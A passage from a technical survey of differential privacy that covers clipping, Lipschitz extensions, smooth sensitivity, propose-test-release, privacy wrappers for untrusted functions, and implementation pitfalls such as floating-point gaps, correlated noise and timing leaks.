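The simplest sound remedy is to limit the output. Clipping a vector v to norm C means computing

clip(v) = v · min(1, C/‖v‖),

which is the point closest to v in the ball of radius C. Two clipped vectors are at most 2C apart, so the sensitivity is at most 2C whatever function produced them.

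Clipping also has Lipschitz constant 1. Let p and q be the clipped versions of v and u. Since p is the closest point to v in the ball, moving from p towards q cannot reduce the distance to v, and therefore (v − p)·(q − p) ≤ 0. In the same way, (u − q)·(p − q) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives

‖q − p‖² ≤ (u − v)·(q − p) ≤ ‖u − v‖·‖q − p‖,

so ‖q − p‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖. Any bound L·r on the sensitivity therefore survives the clipping.

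DP-SGD clips each record's gradient separately to norm at most C, so replacing one record moves the average over n records by at most 2C/n. Clipping only the average would give a sensitivity of 2C, because one huge gradient could move the clipped average from one vector of norm C to its opposite, and the noise would have to be n times as large for the same privacy guarantee.

Clipping introduces bias. Suppose a model has a single parameter w and its loss on a record z is (w − z)²/2. If 900 records have z = 0 and 100 have z = 10, the total loss is smallest at the mean, w = 1, where 900 gradients equal 1 and 100 equal −9. Clipping at C = 1 turns each −9 into −1. The average gradient at w = 1 is then 0.8 instead of 0, so training lowers w until it settles at 1/9. More data of the same kind would reduce the noise but not this error. For any C up to 9, training settles at C/9, so removing the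 bias requires C = 9 and nine times as much noise as C = 1.

The curator also has to choose C either without looking at the private data or with a private mechanism. If C were the largest gradient norm in the dataset, the amount of noise would again reveal information.

Clipping does little for the median, because the incomes already lie in a known range. It helps only if the curator can name a much narrower range in advance.

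### Extending a function from well-behaved inputs

Sometimes a function has a small Lipschitz constant L on a set S of typical inputs but not elsewhere. If its output is a single number, one can keep its values on S and redefine it everywhere else so that the constant L holds for all inputs. McShane's formula from 1934 does this:

f̂(x) = inf over y in S of f(y) + L·d(x, y).

The infimum is the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum when some y attains it. The function f̂ agrees with f on S. For any x in S, choosing y = x gives f̂(x) ≤ f(x). Since f is L-Lipschitz on S, f(y) + L·d(x, y) ≥ f(x) for every y in S, so f̂(x) ≥ f(x).

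The Lipschitz bound follows from the triangle inequality. For any two inputs x and x′ and every y, f(y) + L·d(x, y) ≤ f(y) + L·d(x′, y) + L·d(x, x′). Taking the infimum over y on both sides gives f̂(x) ≤ f̂(x′) + L·d(x, x′), and the same holds with x and x′ swapped.

The number of friendships in a social network is a good test case. Neighbouring networks again differ by one person and all of that person's friendships. In a network of n people, removing one person can lower the count by up to n − 1. Let S be the set of networks in which nobody has more than D friends. Within S, removing one person lowers the count by at most D, so L = D. For D = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact condition gives σ = 37. Without the limit on friends, it gives σ = 3,730 for a network of 1,001 people.

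Networks outside S get the same privacy guarantee, but the answer may be inaccurate. Suppose one person is friends with 1,000 others, who have no other friendships, so the true count is 1,000. Removing that person gives a network in S that is one step away and has no friendships, so f̂ is at most 0 + 10·1 = 10. It is also at least 10, because every network in S is at least one step away.

Computing f̂ from the formula would require searching an enormous number of networks. For this particular count, Raskhodnikova and Smith describe an efficient extension from earlier work, which equals half the largest flow through a system of pipes. Each person appears once on the left and once on the right. A source sends up to D units to each person on the left, and each person on the right passes up to D units to a sink. Each friendship adds two pipes, one from each friend on the left to the other on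 the right, and each pipe carries up to one unit. If nobody has more than D friends, the largest flow is exactly twice the number of friendships. Adding a person increases the largest flow by at most 2D, D for each side, so half the flow changes by at most D. In the example with the popular person, half the flow is 10, the same value that McShane's formula gives.

Capping each person's number of friends at D does not work. Raskhodnikova and Smith point out that removing the popular person reduces 1,000 other people's friend counts from 1 to 0, and a cap of 10 does not prevent that.

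Efficient extensions can be hard to find. Kalemaj, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Node-Differentially Private Estimation of the Number of Connected Components*, construct one for the number of connected components in a network. Adding a single node linked to every other node would merge all the components into one, so no node-private mechanism can be accurate on every network. They compute their extension by solving a linear program, and it is exact whenever the network has a spanning forest in which no node has more than D edges.

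When the output is a vector, an extension may need a larger Lipschitz constant than the original function. Raskhodnikova and Smith give an example with three inputs at distance 2 from each other and a fourth at distance 1 from each of them. If f maps the first three to the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, its Lipschitz constant is ½. To keep that constant, an extension would have to place the fourth output within ½ of all three corners, which is impossible because even the centre of the triangle is 0.577 away from them.

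One can always extend each of p coordinates separately, but the Euclidean Lipschitz constant may then grow by a factor of √p, which is about 28 for 768 coordinates. If the distance between inputs is also Euclidean, Kirszbraun's theorem guarantees an extension with the original constant. Distances between networks are not Euclidean, so each function needs its own construction. For the sorted list of everybody's number of friends, Raskhodnikova and Smith constructed an extension that raises the sensitivity bound only from 2D to 3D. That bound is in the L1 norm, so it also bounds the Euclidean sensitivity used to calibrate Gaussian noise.

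The curator still has to choose D, and a smaller D means less noise but more bias. Raskhodnikova and Smith also give a private method for choosing D whose error is O(log log n) times that of the best choice.

In *Node-private community estimation in stochastic block models*, Marchis, D'souza and colleagues (2026) use efficient extensions to sort the members of a random network into communities. They also prove that the share of misplaced members can go to zero only if ε grows without limit as the network grows, so even a good extension doesn't make every task compatible with strong privacy.

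### Smooth sensitivity

Noise scaled to the local sensitivity fails because the local sensitivity can jump between neighbours. Nissim and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that changes slowly. For a number β > 0, the smooth sensitivity of f at x is

S(x) = max over all datasets y of LS(y) · e^(−β·d(x, y)),

where d counts the records that differ. Choosing y = x shows that S(x) is at least LS(x). If x and x′ are neighbours, d(x, y) and d(x′, y) differ by at most 1 for every y, so S(x) and S(x′) differ by at most a factor of e^β.

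The output distributions for two neighbours now differ in two ways. Their centres are up to S(x) apart, and their widths differ by a factor of up to e^β. Nissim and colleagues spend half of ε and δ on each difference. For an output with k coordinates and ε below 1, they use Gaussian noise with

σ = 5·√(2 ln(2/δ)) · S(x)/ε and β = ε/(4·(k + ln(2/δ))).

The proof has a small error at the end: its steps establish δ·(1 + e^(ε/2))/2 instead of the theorem's δ, which is up to 32% larger. The factor 5, however, is much larger than necessary, because the first half of the proof only requires σ/S(x) to satisfy the exact condition for ε/2 and δ/2. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, using that condition lowers σ/S(x) from 24.7 to 7.35.

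Take 10,001 incomes spread evenly between 0 and 1,000,000, about 100 apart. The local sensitivity of the median is 100. Someone who replaces j incomes next to the median can widen the gap there to (j + 1)·100, so

S(x) = max over j of (j + 1)·100·e^(−βj).

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, β is 0.0189. The maximum is at j = 52, which gives S(x) ≈ 1,980. The curator therefore adds noise with σ ≈ 14,600, compared with 3.73 million for noise calibrated to the ordinary sensitivity. The curator can also publish an approximate value of σ, since ln S(x) changes by at most β between neighbours.

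Smooth sensitivity suits outputs with few coordinates. With 768 coordinates, β drops to 0.00032, so the local sensitivity of a dataset that differs from the actual one in 1,000 records is still weighted at 73%. The method then offers little advantage unless f also has low local sensitivity on datasets far from the actual one.

Nissim and colleagues also give alternatives to Gaussian noise with heavier tails that achieve δ = 0. Hladík and Tětek propose a newer family, PolyPlace, which approaches Laplace noise as a limiting case. Computing S(x) is harder than choosing the noise, because it requires the local sensitivity of every dataset. The median has a fast algorithm, but the computation is NP-hard for some functions.

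### Propose, test, release

Dwork and Lei introduced another approach in 2009, in which the curator guesses a bound on the local sensitivity and checks it privately. With Gaussian noise it works as follows:

1. Propose a bound b without looking at the data.
2. Compute γ, the smallest number of records that must change before the local sensitivity exceeds b.
3. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to γ, and refuse to answer if the result is at most ln(1/δ)/ε.
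4. Otherwise, release f(x) with Gaussian noise calibrated to sensitivity b for ε and δ.

Changing one record changes γ by at most 1, so the decision to answer or refuse satisfies pure ε-differential privacy. If the local sensitivity at x exceeds b, then γ = 0 and the curator answers only if the Laplace noise exceeds ln(1/δ)/ε, which happens with probability δ/2. If the local sensitivity is at most b, every neighbour's output is within b of f(x), so the Gaussian noise suffices. In both cases the procedure satisfies (2ε, δ)-differential privacy.

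For the evenly spread incomes, let b = 4,000 and ε = 0.5 in each part. Someone would have to replace 40 incomes to create a gap wider than 4,000, so γ = 40, well above the threshold of 23. The curator refuses about once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise adds noise with σ ≈ 28,100. On dataset A, replacing a single income can raise the local sensitivity to 1,000,000, so the curator almost always refuses.

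| Noise scaled to | Value for the median | σ | Private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | 100 | 373 | No |
| Smooth sensitivity | 1,980 | 14,600 | Yes |
| Proposed and tested bound | 4,000 | 28,100 | Yes |
| Ordinary sensitivity | 1,000,000 | 3,730,000 | Yes |

All rows use a total ε of 1 and a δ of about 10⁻⁵.

*Renyi Differential Privacy of Propose-Test-Release* (2022) bounds the Rényi divergence of propose-test-release (PTR), and *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* (2025) converts PTR into a mechanism with δ = 0. *Generalized PTR* tests the privacy loss itself instead of the local sensitivity, so it also covers functions with infinite sensitivity.

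### Testing the local Lipschitz constant of a network

Computing γ for a neural network is infeasible because it would require the local sensitivity at every possible input. In *Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release*, Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues (2023) found a substitute. In their setting, a phone encodes a private image with a public network and sends a noisy version of the result to a server for classification. The authors treat inputs at most R apart as neighbours.

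The phone proposes a bound b on the network's local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance within a ball around the input. It then searches for the largest radius, starting from R, at which the bound holds, and halves it. If the bound fails at R, the phone uses 0. It adds Laplace noise of scale R/ε to the result and answers only if the total exceeds ln(1/δ)·R/ε.

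This test's privacy depends on the half radius changing by at most R between neighbours. If the bound holds within radius ρ of x, it also holds within radius ρ − R of every neighbour x′, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. When both inputs have a valid radius, the half radii therefore differ by at most R/2. When x has a valid radius but x′ does not, ρ must be below 2R, so the half radius drops from less than R to 0. Without the halving, the radius could drop by almost 2R.

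To pass the test half the time, b must hold far beyond neighbours, within a distance of 2·ln(1/δ)/ε times R. For ε = 1, this distance is about 6R at δ = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, and 23R at δ = 10⁻⁵. A δ of 0.05 is far above the values usually considered safe.

Singh and colleagues release the output with Laplace noise of scale b/ε. Since b is a ratio, this adds enough noise only if R is at most 1, as it is in their experiments. The correct scale for any R is b·R/ε. With Gaussian noise, the phone would calibrate σ to a sensitivity of b·R, with b measured in the Euclidean norm. A more serious error is that the printed pseudocode evaluates the Lipschitz constant at the fixed radius R instead of the search's current radius. Implementations should follow the definitions in the text rather than the pseudocode.

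The computation is feasible because the networks are small and another public network first compresses each image to only 8 to 10 coordinates. The whole procedure took 2 seconds for a handwritten digit and 3.5 seconds for a face on an ordinary processor. The time grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates, and the solver handles only ReLU networks.

For the digits, the best training method gave 51% accuracy at ε = 1 and 89% at ε = 5, compared with 93% without noise. When all images counted as neighbours, accuracy at ε = 1 was 11%, about the same as guessing. The higher accuracy comes with a narrower guarantee, which covers only images that the compressing network places within R of each other.

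### Functions from an untrusted analyst

So far the curator has known what f does. But some systems let outside analysts submit their own programs, and an analyst may claim a false Lipschitz constant. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (Lange, Linder and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which the program returns 10/ε if a particular person has an illness and 0 otherwise, and the analyst claims a constant of 1. If the curator believes the claim and adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, the analyst can guess the person's status from the output with an error rate of 0.3%. Honest analysts can also get the constant wrong, and Lange and colleagues note that privacy libraries have seriously underestimated the sensitivity of functions as simple as sums.

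Checking a claim that a program's Lipschitz constant is at most c is NP-hard in general. Suppose the program takes a string of bits and returns 2c if the bits satisfy a certain logical formula and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the formula is false when all bits are 0. If some string satisfies the formula, changing its bits to 0 one at a time changes the output by 2c at some step. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most c exactly when no string satisfies the formula, so checking the claim would solve the satisfiability problem.

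A local Lipschitz filter avoids the need to check whether f is c-Lipschitz by replacing it with a function g that always is. If the analyst's claim that f is c-Lipschitz is true, g equals f, so the filter doesn't change the value to which noise is added. The curator computes g(x) by running f on x and on other datasets, then adds noise calibrated to c.

McShane's formula, with the minimum taken over all datasets, already gives such a g:

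g(x) = min over all y of f(y) + c·d(x, y).

For 1,000 people with one bit each, however, it requires running f on 2¹⁰⁰⁰ datasets. This becomes manageable if f has a limited range. For example, if c = 1 and the outputs lie between 0 and 3, a dataset that differs from x in three or more bits cannot lower the minimum, so only 500,501 datasets need to be checked.

Lange and colleagues construct filters that need a similar amount of computation and also keep g close to f when the claim is false. They prove that when inputs have d bits and outputs lie between 0 and r, any filter needs at least (d/r)^(Ω(r)) runs of f in the worst case, where Ω(r) means at least a constant times r. If the range is unlimited, this lower bound is exponential in d. They avoid it when releasing a single value by running the small-range filter repeatedly in a noisy binary search, which increases the noise by a factor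 logarithmic in the range.

### Looking only at subsets of the data

Filters also run f on datasets that contain records nobody has submitted. The number of possible records is often enormous, and an invented outlier can greatly change the output of many functions. In *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions*, Linder, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2025) develop mechanisms that run f only on the actual dataset and on subsets formed by removing at most λ records. They call a mechanism a privacy wrapper if it is differentially private for every f and every claim the analyst makes. Neighbouring datasets here differ by the addition or removal of one record.

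Subset-Extension, one of the wrappers by Linder and colleagues, uses a claimed Lipschitz constant c. It searches for a large subset of the data on which f remains c-Lipschitz when further records are removed. A noisy test in the style of propose-test-release checks whether the largest such subset is big enough. If the test fails, the wrapper returns no answer. Otherwise it computes a substitute for f(x) from the subsets on which f is c-Lipschitz. An earlier wrapper, TAHOE, picked one of the largest subsets arbitrarily, so its value could change by about λ·c between neighbouring datasets. Subset-Extension averages over many size thresholds instead, which reduces this change to a constant times c. If f is c-Lipschitz on all subsets with at most λ records removed, where λ is of order ln(1/δ)/ε, the output is f(x) plus Laplace noise of order c/ε.

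Their other main wrapper, Sens-o-Matic, needs no claim about sensitivity, only a finite list of k possible outputs. It first replaces f(x) with the largest value of f on any sufficiently large subset of x. Adding a record can never decrease this new function. For each possible output y, the wrapper then counts how many records must be removed to bring the function down to y. Changing one record may change the function's value a lot, but it changes this count by at most 1, so the wrapper can use the count to choose an output privately. With probability at least 1 − β, the result lies between the smallest and largest values of f on subsets of x with at most λ records removed, where λ is of order ln(k/β)/ε for pure differential privacy.

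This gives accurate averages, even though adding one extreme record could move an average arbitrarily far. If 10,000 values lie within an interval of length 10, removing up to 50 of them moves the average by at most 10·50/9,950 ≈ 0.05. Neither the curator nor the analyst has to know where the interval is.

The number of subsets makes the wrappers impractical. With the constants in the printed version of Subset-Extension, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, λ is 777. For 10,000 records, that means more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. The noise has a scale of 600·c/ε, compared with c/ε when the curator can trust the claim. Better constants would help, but Linder and colleagues prove that any wrapper that is accurate for all Lipschitz functions with k possible outputs needs at least

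n^(Ω(ln(min(k/β, 1/δ))/ε))

runs of f on a dataset of n records, even if it may run f on datasets that are not subsets. A curator who can read the program and prove a bound avoids this cost.

A curator who cannot read the program that computes f can use an easier method that is accurate for fewer functions. Nissim and colleagues propose running f on many small samples of the data and combining the results. In a simple version, the curator splits 10,000 records at random into 100 blocks, runs the program once on each, clips the results to a range of length 100 and averages them. Replacing one record affects only one block, so the average moves by at most 1, whatever the program does with its block. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Gaussian noise with σ = 3.73 is enough. The answer is useful if a block of 100 records gives roughly the same result as the full dataset, as it often does for an average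 or a median. The method would fail for a count of all records, which is 100 on each block instead of 10,000.

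## Requirements on the release itself

In a blog post, NIST identifies adding the wrong amount of noise and miscalculating the sensitivity as two common privacy bugs. But even if Δ and σ are correct, the way the curator generates, reuses or reports the noise can break the guarantee.

### A standard deviation that depends on the data

The proofs compare two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ. If σ depends on private data, neighbouring datasets can get noise with different standard deviations, as with noise scaled to the local sensitivity of the median.

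It is easy to miss that the noise scale depends on private data. Suppose a curator averages n records from the unit ball and scales the noise to a sensitivity of 2/n. This is correct if n is fixed and public, but if neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of a record, n is itself private. At n = 1,000, one person changes σ by 0.1%. With a few coordinates, nobody could notice the change. With 10 million coordinates, as in the gradient of a modest neural network, the length of the noise vector determines σ to within about 0.02%. Someone who knows both candidate datasets can tell them apart with about 99% accuracy, whatever the noise multiplier.

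The remedy is to use only public numbers. The curator can divide the sum by a constant N chosen in advance, which gives a sensitivity of 1/N for addition and removal. Cheng and colleagues do something similar in their image generator. The ideal average divides by a quantity computed from the private images, so they divide by a public constant instead and accept a less faithful average.

Discarding unwelcome outputs also makes the noise depend on the data. Suppose a count is 0 or 1, the noise is calibrated to (1, 10⁻⁵), and the program redraws any noise larger than 3σ. Outputs between 3σ and 3σ + 1 are then possible only if the count is 1, in which case they occur with probability 0.0018, so δ is 180 times the intended value. Moving an implausible output to the nearest end of a public range is safe because it is post-processing.

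### Functions with randomness of their own

The function f itself may be random. It might crop an image at random, for example, or switch off random neurons. Write f(x, r) for its output when its random choices come out as r. The guarantee still holds under three conditions: r has the same distribution for every input, r is independent of the Gaussian noise, and

‖f(x, r) − f(x′, r)‖ ≤ Δ for all neighbours x and x′ and every r.

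To prove this, fix r. The function is now deterministic with sensitivity at most Δ, so for Gaussian noise z and any set S,

Pr[f(x, r) + z ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(x′, r) + z ∈ S] + δ.

Averaging both sides over r gives the same inequality for the whole mechanism, since r has the same distribution on both sides. The curator may publish r, because the argument also works if S depends on r. If the sensitivity bound fails with probability η over r, the guarantee holds with δ + η in place of δ.

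Bounding the sensitivity of the average output is not enough. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and f returns 1,000x with probability 1/1,000 and 0 otherwise. The average output is x, which has sensitivity 1. Noise calibrated to that sensitivity is a thousand times too small when f returns 1,000x, so δ cannot be much below 0.001.

Any randomness in f must also come from a source independent of the data. Suppose f multiplies x by a random sign, and neighbouring inputs differ by at most 1. With the same sign, 100 and 101 give outputs 1 apart. But if a programmer derives the random seed from the input file to make results reproducible, the two inputs can get opposite signs, which puts their outputs 201 apart.

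### Fresh noise in every direction

Each new value needs new, independent noise. If a program restarts every night with the same seed, it adds identical noise to Monday's and Tuesday's totals, and subtracting one published total from the other gives the exact change. Publishing a stored noisy answer again is harmless because it reveals nothing new.

The noise must also be unpredictable, or an outsider could subtract it. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, warns that many standard random number sources are not cryptographic and so are unsuitable for privacy. A cryptographic generator fixes this, but the privacy guarantee then holds only against people who cannot break the generator.

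The noise can have different strengths in different directions, and its coordinates can be correlated. Let Σ be its covariance matrix, so that u·Σu is the variance of the noise along a unit vector u. If Σ is invertible, multiplying the output by Σ^(−1/2) turns the noise into independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Anyone can do or undo this multiplication, so it doesn't affect how hard two inputs are to tell apart. The mechanism therefore satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy exactly when the exact condition holds with Δ/σ replaced by

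μ = max √(v·Σ⁻¹v) over all differences v = f(x) − f(x′) between neighbours.

If the noise is independent across coordinates with the same standard deviation σ, this is again Δ/σ. A curator who knows only that ‖v‖ ≤ Δ can use the upper bound Δ/s, where s is the smallest standard deviation of the noise in any direction.

If Σ is not invertible, some direction gets no noise. The guarantee then fails if the outputs of two neighbours differ in that direction, as with the exact zeros in masked images.

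A curator may want to adjust the noise in a histogram to sum to zero, so that the published total is exact. If neighbours differ by the addition or removal of a record, the guarantee fails because their exact totals differ. If they differ by replacement, their totals are equal and every difference v between their histograms lies in directions that have noise. The guarantee then holds with μ = √2/σ, as it does for independent noise.

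### When correlated noise is better

Correlated noise can also be more accurate than independent noise. Lebeda (2024), in *Better Gaussian Mechanism using Correlated Noise*, shows this for d counts when neighbours differ by the addition or removal of one person. Each person may affect all d counts, so Δ = √d, and independent noise needs a standard deviation of m√d, where m is the noise multiplier. Lebeda's mechanism adds two kinds of noise:

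- one shared Gaussian number, with variance m²(√d + 1)/4, to all the counts;
- an independent Gaussian number, with variance m²(d + √d)/4, to each count.

The variances add up to m²(√d + 1)²/4, so the noise on each count has standard deviation m(√d + 1)/2. For 100 counts, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard deviation is 20.5 instead of 37.3.

The reduction in noise is possible because adding a person can only raise counts and removing one can only lower them. An added person raises each count by 0 or 1, which is ½ plus or minus ½. The first ½ is the same for everybody, so the shared noise can hide it with little added error. The remaining ±½ terms form a vector of norm √d/2, half the original sensitivity.

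The formula for general covariance confirms the guarantee. Write D = d + √d. For a person who appears in k of the counts,

v·Σ⁻¹v = (4/(m²D)) · (k − k²/D).

This is largest at k = D/2, where it equals 1/m², so μ is at most 1/m.

The drawback is that shared noise doesn't cancel when someone adds the counts. For 100 counts, the noise on their sum has standard deviation 174m, compared with 100m for independent noise, but differences between two counts become almost twice as accurate. Nikolov and Tang have studied the general problem of choosing the best covariance for averages of records from a bounded set.

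### Repeated releases

A curator who publishes several results from the same data has to account for them together. If release i has parameter μᵢ = Δᵢ/σᵢ and all the noise is independent, the releases together satisfy μ-Gaussian differential privacy with

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …).

The rule holds because dividing each output by its σᵢ and stacking the results into one vector gives a single release with noise of standard deviation 1, and the squared distance between the stacked outputs of two neighbours is at most the sum of the μᵢ². Dong, Roth and Su proved that the rule also holds when the choice of each query depends on earlier answers.

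If a curator makes 100 releases, each calibrated to ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, each has μ = 0.268 and together they have μ = 2.68, which corresponds to ε ≈ 14.4 at the same δ. An attacker with a false positive rate of 5% has a true positive rate of at most 8.4% after one release, but up to 85% after all 100. To keep the original guarantee for the whole series, the curator must add ten times as much noise to each release, using a multiplier of 37.3 instead of 3.73. If all 100 releases answer the same question, averaging them brings the noise back to that of a single release at 3.73, so repeating the question doesn't improve accuracy.

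Adding up the parameters would give ε = 100 and δ = 0.001, which is also a valid guarantee but far weaker than the one the noise provides.

The sum covers every release that uses a person's data, including those by other organisations. If each person's record enters only one release, and neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one record, then only one term is nonzero for any given pair, and μ is the largest of the μᵢ.

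When each release uses a random subset of the data, the rule is no longer exact, and Cheng and colleagues compute the distribution of the total privacy loss numerically, rounding so that δ is never too low. They also point out a likely accounting error. A random subset improves privacy because any given person is probably not in it, but if the generator draws one subset and reuses it over many steps, that improvement should be counted only once, not at every step.

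### Calibrating to one neighbour relation and reporting another

The curator must calculate Δ under the same neighboring relation it reports. For a sum of vectors with norm at most C, adding or removing a record changes the result by at most C, but replacing one can change it by as much as 2C. Noise calibrated to C for (1, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy under addition or removal gives only (2.2, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy under replacement.

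Replacement can require less noise than addition and removal. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) gives the sensitivity of a sum of numbers between L and U as the larger of |L| and |U| for addition and removal, and as U − L for replacement. For body temperatures between 35 and 42 degrees, these are 42 and 7. A curator who calibrates to 7 but reports the guarantee for addition and removal adds only a sixth of the necessary noise. Software can cause this confusion because, at the time of the study, Google's sum function used addition and removal while IBM's used replacement.

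The mechanism can also turn an addition or removal into a replacement. Cheng and colleagues define neighbours by addition and removal, but in one version they generate each picture from a random subset of fixed size B. An added image that enters the subset replaces another, so they use a sensitivity of 2C/B for the average.

The privacy guarantee of Lebeda's correlated noise depends more on the neighboring relation than that of independent noise does. If one person replaces another, 50 of the 100 counts can rise while the other 50 fall. The Euclidean sensitivity is still 10, so independent noise gives the same guarantee as before. With the correlated noise, μ rises by a factor of 1.9, and at ε = 1 the actual δ is about 0.008 instead of 10⁻⁵.

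### Gaps in computer-generated noise

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits and rounds off the rest. Mironov found that this rounding breaks the Laplace mechanism's privacy guarantee. A typical program starts from a random fraction on an evenly spaced grid, takes its logarithm, scales it and adds it to the true answer. Rounding in these steps makes some results several times as likely as they should be and others impossible, and which ones are impossible depends on the true answer. An output can therefore be possible under x and impossible under x′, so anyone who sees it can rule out x′. All four general-purpose privacy systems that were publicly available in 2012 had this flaw.

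More noise does not close the gaps. Mironov gives the example of a program that adds noise to a count, where the noise is always an even number. An outsider can then tell from the output whether the count is odd or even, however large the noise is.

Gaussian noise has the same floating-point problem. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in several widely used implementations. Its attack on DP-SGD succeeded up to 92.56% of the time.

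Near and colleagues warn in the draft NIST guidelines that rounding may also delete small noise when a program adds it to a very large number. Just below one billion, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 64 apart. Noise with σ = 3.73 practically never reaches half that gap, 32, so adding it to a total of that size leaves the total unchanged.

*How to Break, Then Fix, Differential Privacy on Finite Computers* (Desfontaines and Haney, 2023) describes another class of flaws in several open-source libraries, exploitable through the precision of the released number. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that Chourasia and colleagues recently audited Apple's framework and found several weaknesses caused by its finite number formats.

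Mironov's remedy for Laplace noise, the snapping mechanism, rounds the noisy result to a coarse grid and limits its range, which slightly increases ε. Susag and Hsu (*Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit*, November 2026) checked an implementation of it automatically, using a tool that computes the exact probability of every floating-point output. The tool found the known violation in the ordinary Laplace mechanism and proved that the snapping mechanism is ε-differentially private. The proof covers 16-bit numbers and δ = 0, so it does not apply to Gaussian noise.

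### Sums that move further than Δ

Perfect noise would still leave a problem in f. The proof bounds the sensitivity of a mathematical function, but the program computes a slightly different one. Casacuberta and colleagues found that even a plain sum can be far more sensitive on a computer than on paper, for three reasons:

- **Overflow.** Adding 1 to the largest 32-bit signed integer, 2,147,483,647, usually gives the smallest one, −2,147,483,648. One person can therefore move a sum by about 4.3 billion.
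- **Rounding.** On a machine that keeps three decimal digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000 and 1,000 + 6 gives 1,010. The last records differ by 2 and the sums by 10. For n nearly equal records in floating-point format, this effect can multiply the sensitivity under replacement by n − 1.
- **Order.** In 32-bit arithmetic, 16.8 million ones followed by 8.4 million twos add up to the correct 33.6 million. With the twos first, the running total reaches 16.8 million and then stays there, because adding 1 no longer changes it.

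All the libraries Casacuberta and colleagues studied scaled their noise to the theoretical sensitivity. In one test, the researchers correctly identified which of two neighbouring datasets a library had used in all but 3 of 20,000 runs. If the library had satisfied differential privacy with ε = 0.5, a guesser's accuracy would have been limited to about 62%. The datasets were contrived, and attacking realistic data seems to require carefully chosen queries, so the danger is greatest in systems that answer outsiders' questions. The libraries' developers have made fixes in response.

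For sums, remedies include capping the number of records to prevent overflow and converting floating-point numbers to integers before adding them. For other functions, the curator can prove a bound on the numerical error. If the computed output is always within τ of the true f(x), the program's sensitivity is at most Δ + 2τ by the triangle inequality. This covers a neural network on a graphics processor, where the order of additions may vary between runs, provided τ holds for every order. A curator without such a bound can clip the computed output to norm C and calibrate the noise to 2C, plus a small allowance for rounding in the clipping.

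### Discrete and dithered noise

One way to avoid gaps in the noise is to use whole numbers throughout. In 2020, Canonne, Kamath and Steinke proposed the discrete Gaussian, which takes each integer value z with probability proportional to

e^(−z²/(2σ²)).

If f returns integers and the noise is integer-valued, every integer is a possible output under every input, and a program can draw the noise using exact integer arithmetic. The Rényi divergence between the outputs on two neighbouring inputs is at most αΔ²/(2σ²), the same bound as for continuous noise. The proof is also the same, with a sum over the integers in place of the integral. Completing the square leaves the ratio of a shifted sum to an unshifted one, which is at most 1 because shifting never increases the sum. Balle and Wang's exact condition does not automatically carry over, so ε and δ need a separate calculation.

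The outputs of a real-valued function, such as a neural network, have to be rounded to a grid first, which raises the sensitivity. With grid spacing h and d coordinates, the new sensitivity is at most Δ + h√d. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (Kalinin and Pagh, 2026) gives the increase as h√d/2 for rounding to the nearest grid point, but this is too small in general. For example, 0.49h and 0.51h are 0.02h apart but round to 0 and h, so rounding increases the distance between them by 0.98h, which is more than h/2. For the embedding with 768 coordinates and Δ = 2, a spacing of 0.01 raises the sensitivity bound to 2.28, and a spacing of 0.001 raises it to 2.03.

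The mechanism that Kalinin and Pagh propose doesn't depend on that bound, because it rounds after adding the noise. In principle it works in three steps:

1. Choose a grid with spacing ξ and shift it by a random offset, which may be public.
2. Add ordinary Gaussian noise to f(x).
3. Round each coordinate to the nearest point of the shifted grid.

The last step is post-processing for every value of the offset, so the release has the same guarantee as the Gaussian mechanism, including the exact condition and the rule for repeated releases. The program draws the grid point directly, without generating the continuous noise, because the probability of each grid point is a difference between two values of Φ.

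Averaged over the random offset, rounding has the same effect as adding uniform noise between −ξ/2 and ξ/2. The variance becomes σ² + ξ²/12, so even a grid as coarse as ξ = σ raises the standard deviation by only 4%. A coarse grid also needs fewer random bits. At ξ = σ, each coordinate contains at most 2.7 bits of secret randomness, however large σ is. For the embedding with σ = 7.46, discrete Gaussian noise on a grid of 0.001 contains about 15 bits per coordinate. Cryptographic random bits are slow to produce, and Kalinin and Pagh note that training the language model VaultGemma privately took petabytes of randomness.

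In DP-SGD tests on an image classifier and a text classifier, the mechanism closely matched the accuracy of ordinary Gaussian noise, and training took 3% to 7% longer with cryptographic randomness. The discrete Gaussian added about 45% to training time for the image classifier and 320% for the text classifier. The implementation does most of its arithmetic in double precision and switches to higher precision when double precision cannot reliably decide a result, so the guarantee depends on detecting those cases correctly. The mechanism also takes the computed f(x) as given and cannot correct for an underestimated sensitivity.

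### Running time and other leaks

None of these methods hides how long the program runs. Jin and colleagues found that common samplers for discrete Laplace and Gaussian noise take longer for some values than for others, so an attacker can infer the size of the noise from the running time. Their timing attack on a private sum with discrete Laplace noise succeeded up to 99.65% of the time. Kalinin and Pagh list timing as an open problem for their mechanism. A curator who publishes results on a fixed schedule avoids this leak, but a system that answers queries on demand has to make its response time independent of the data and the noise.

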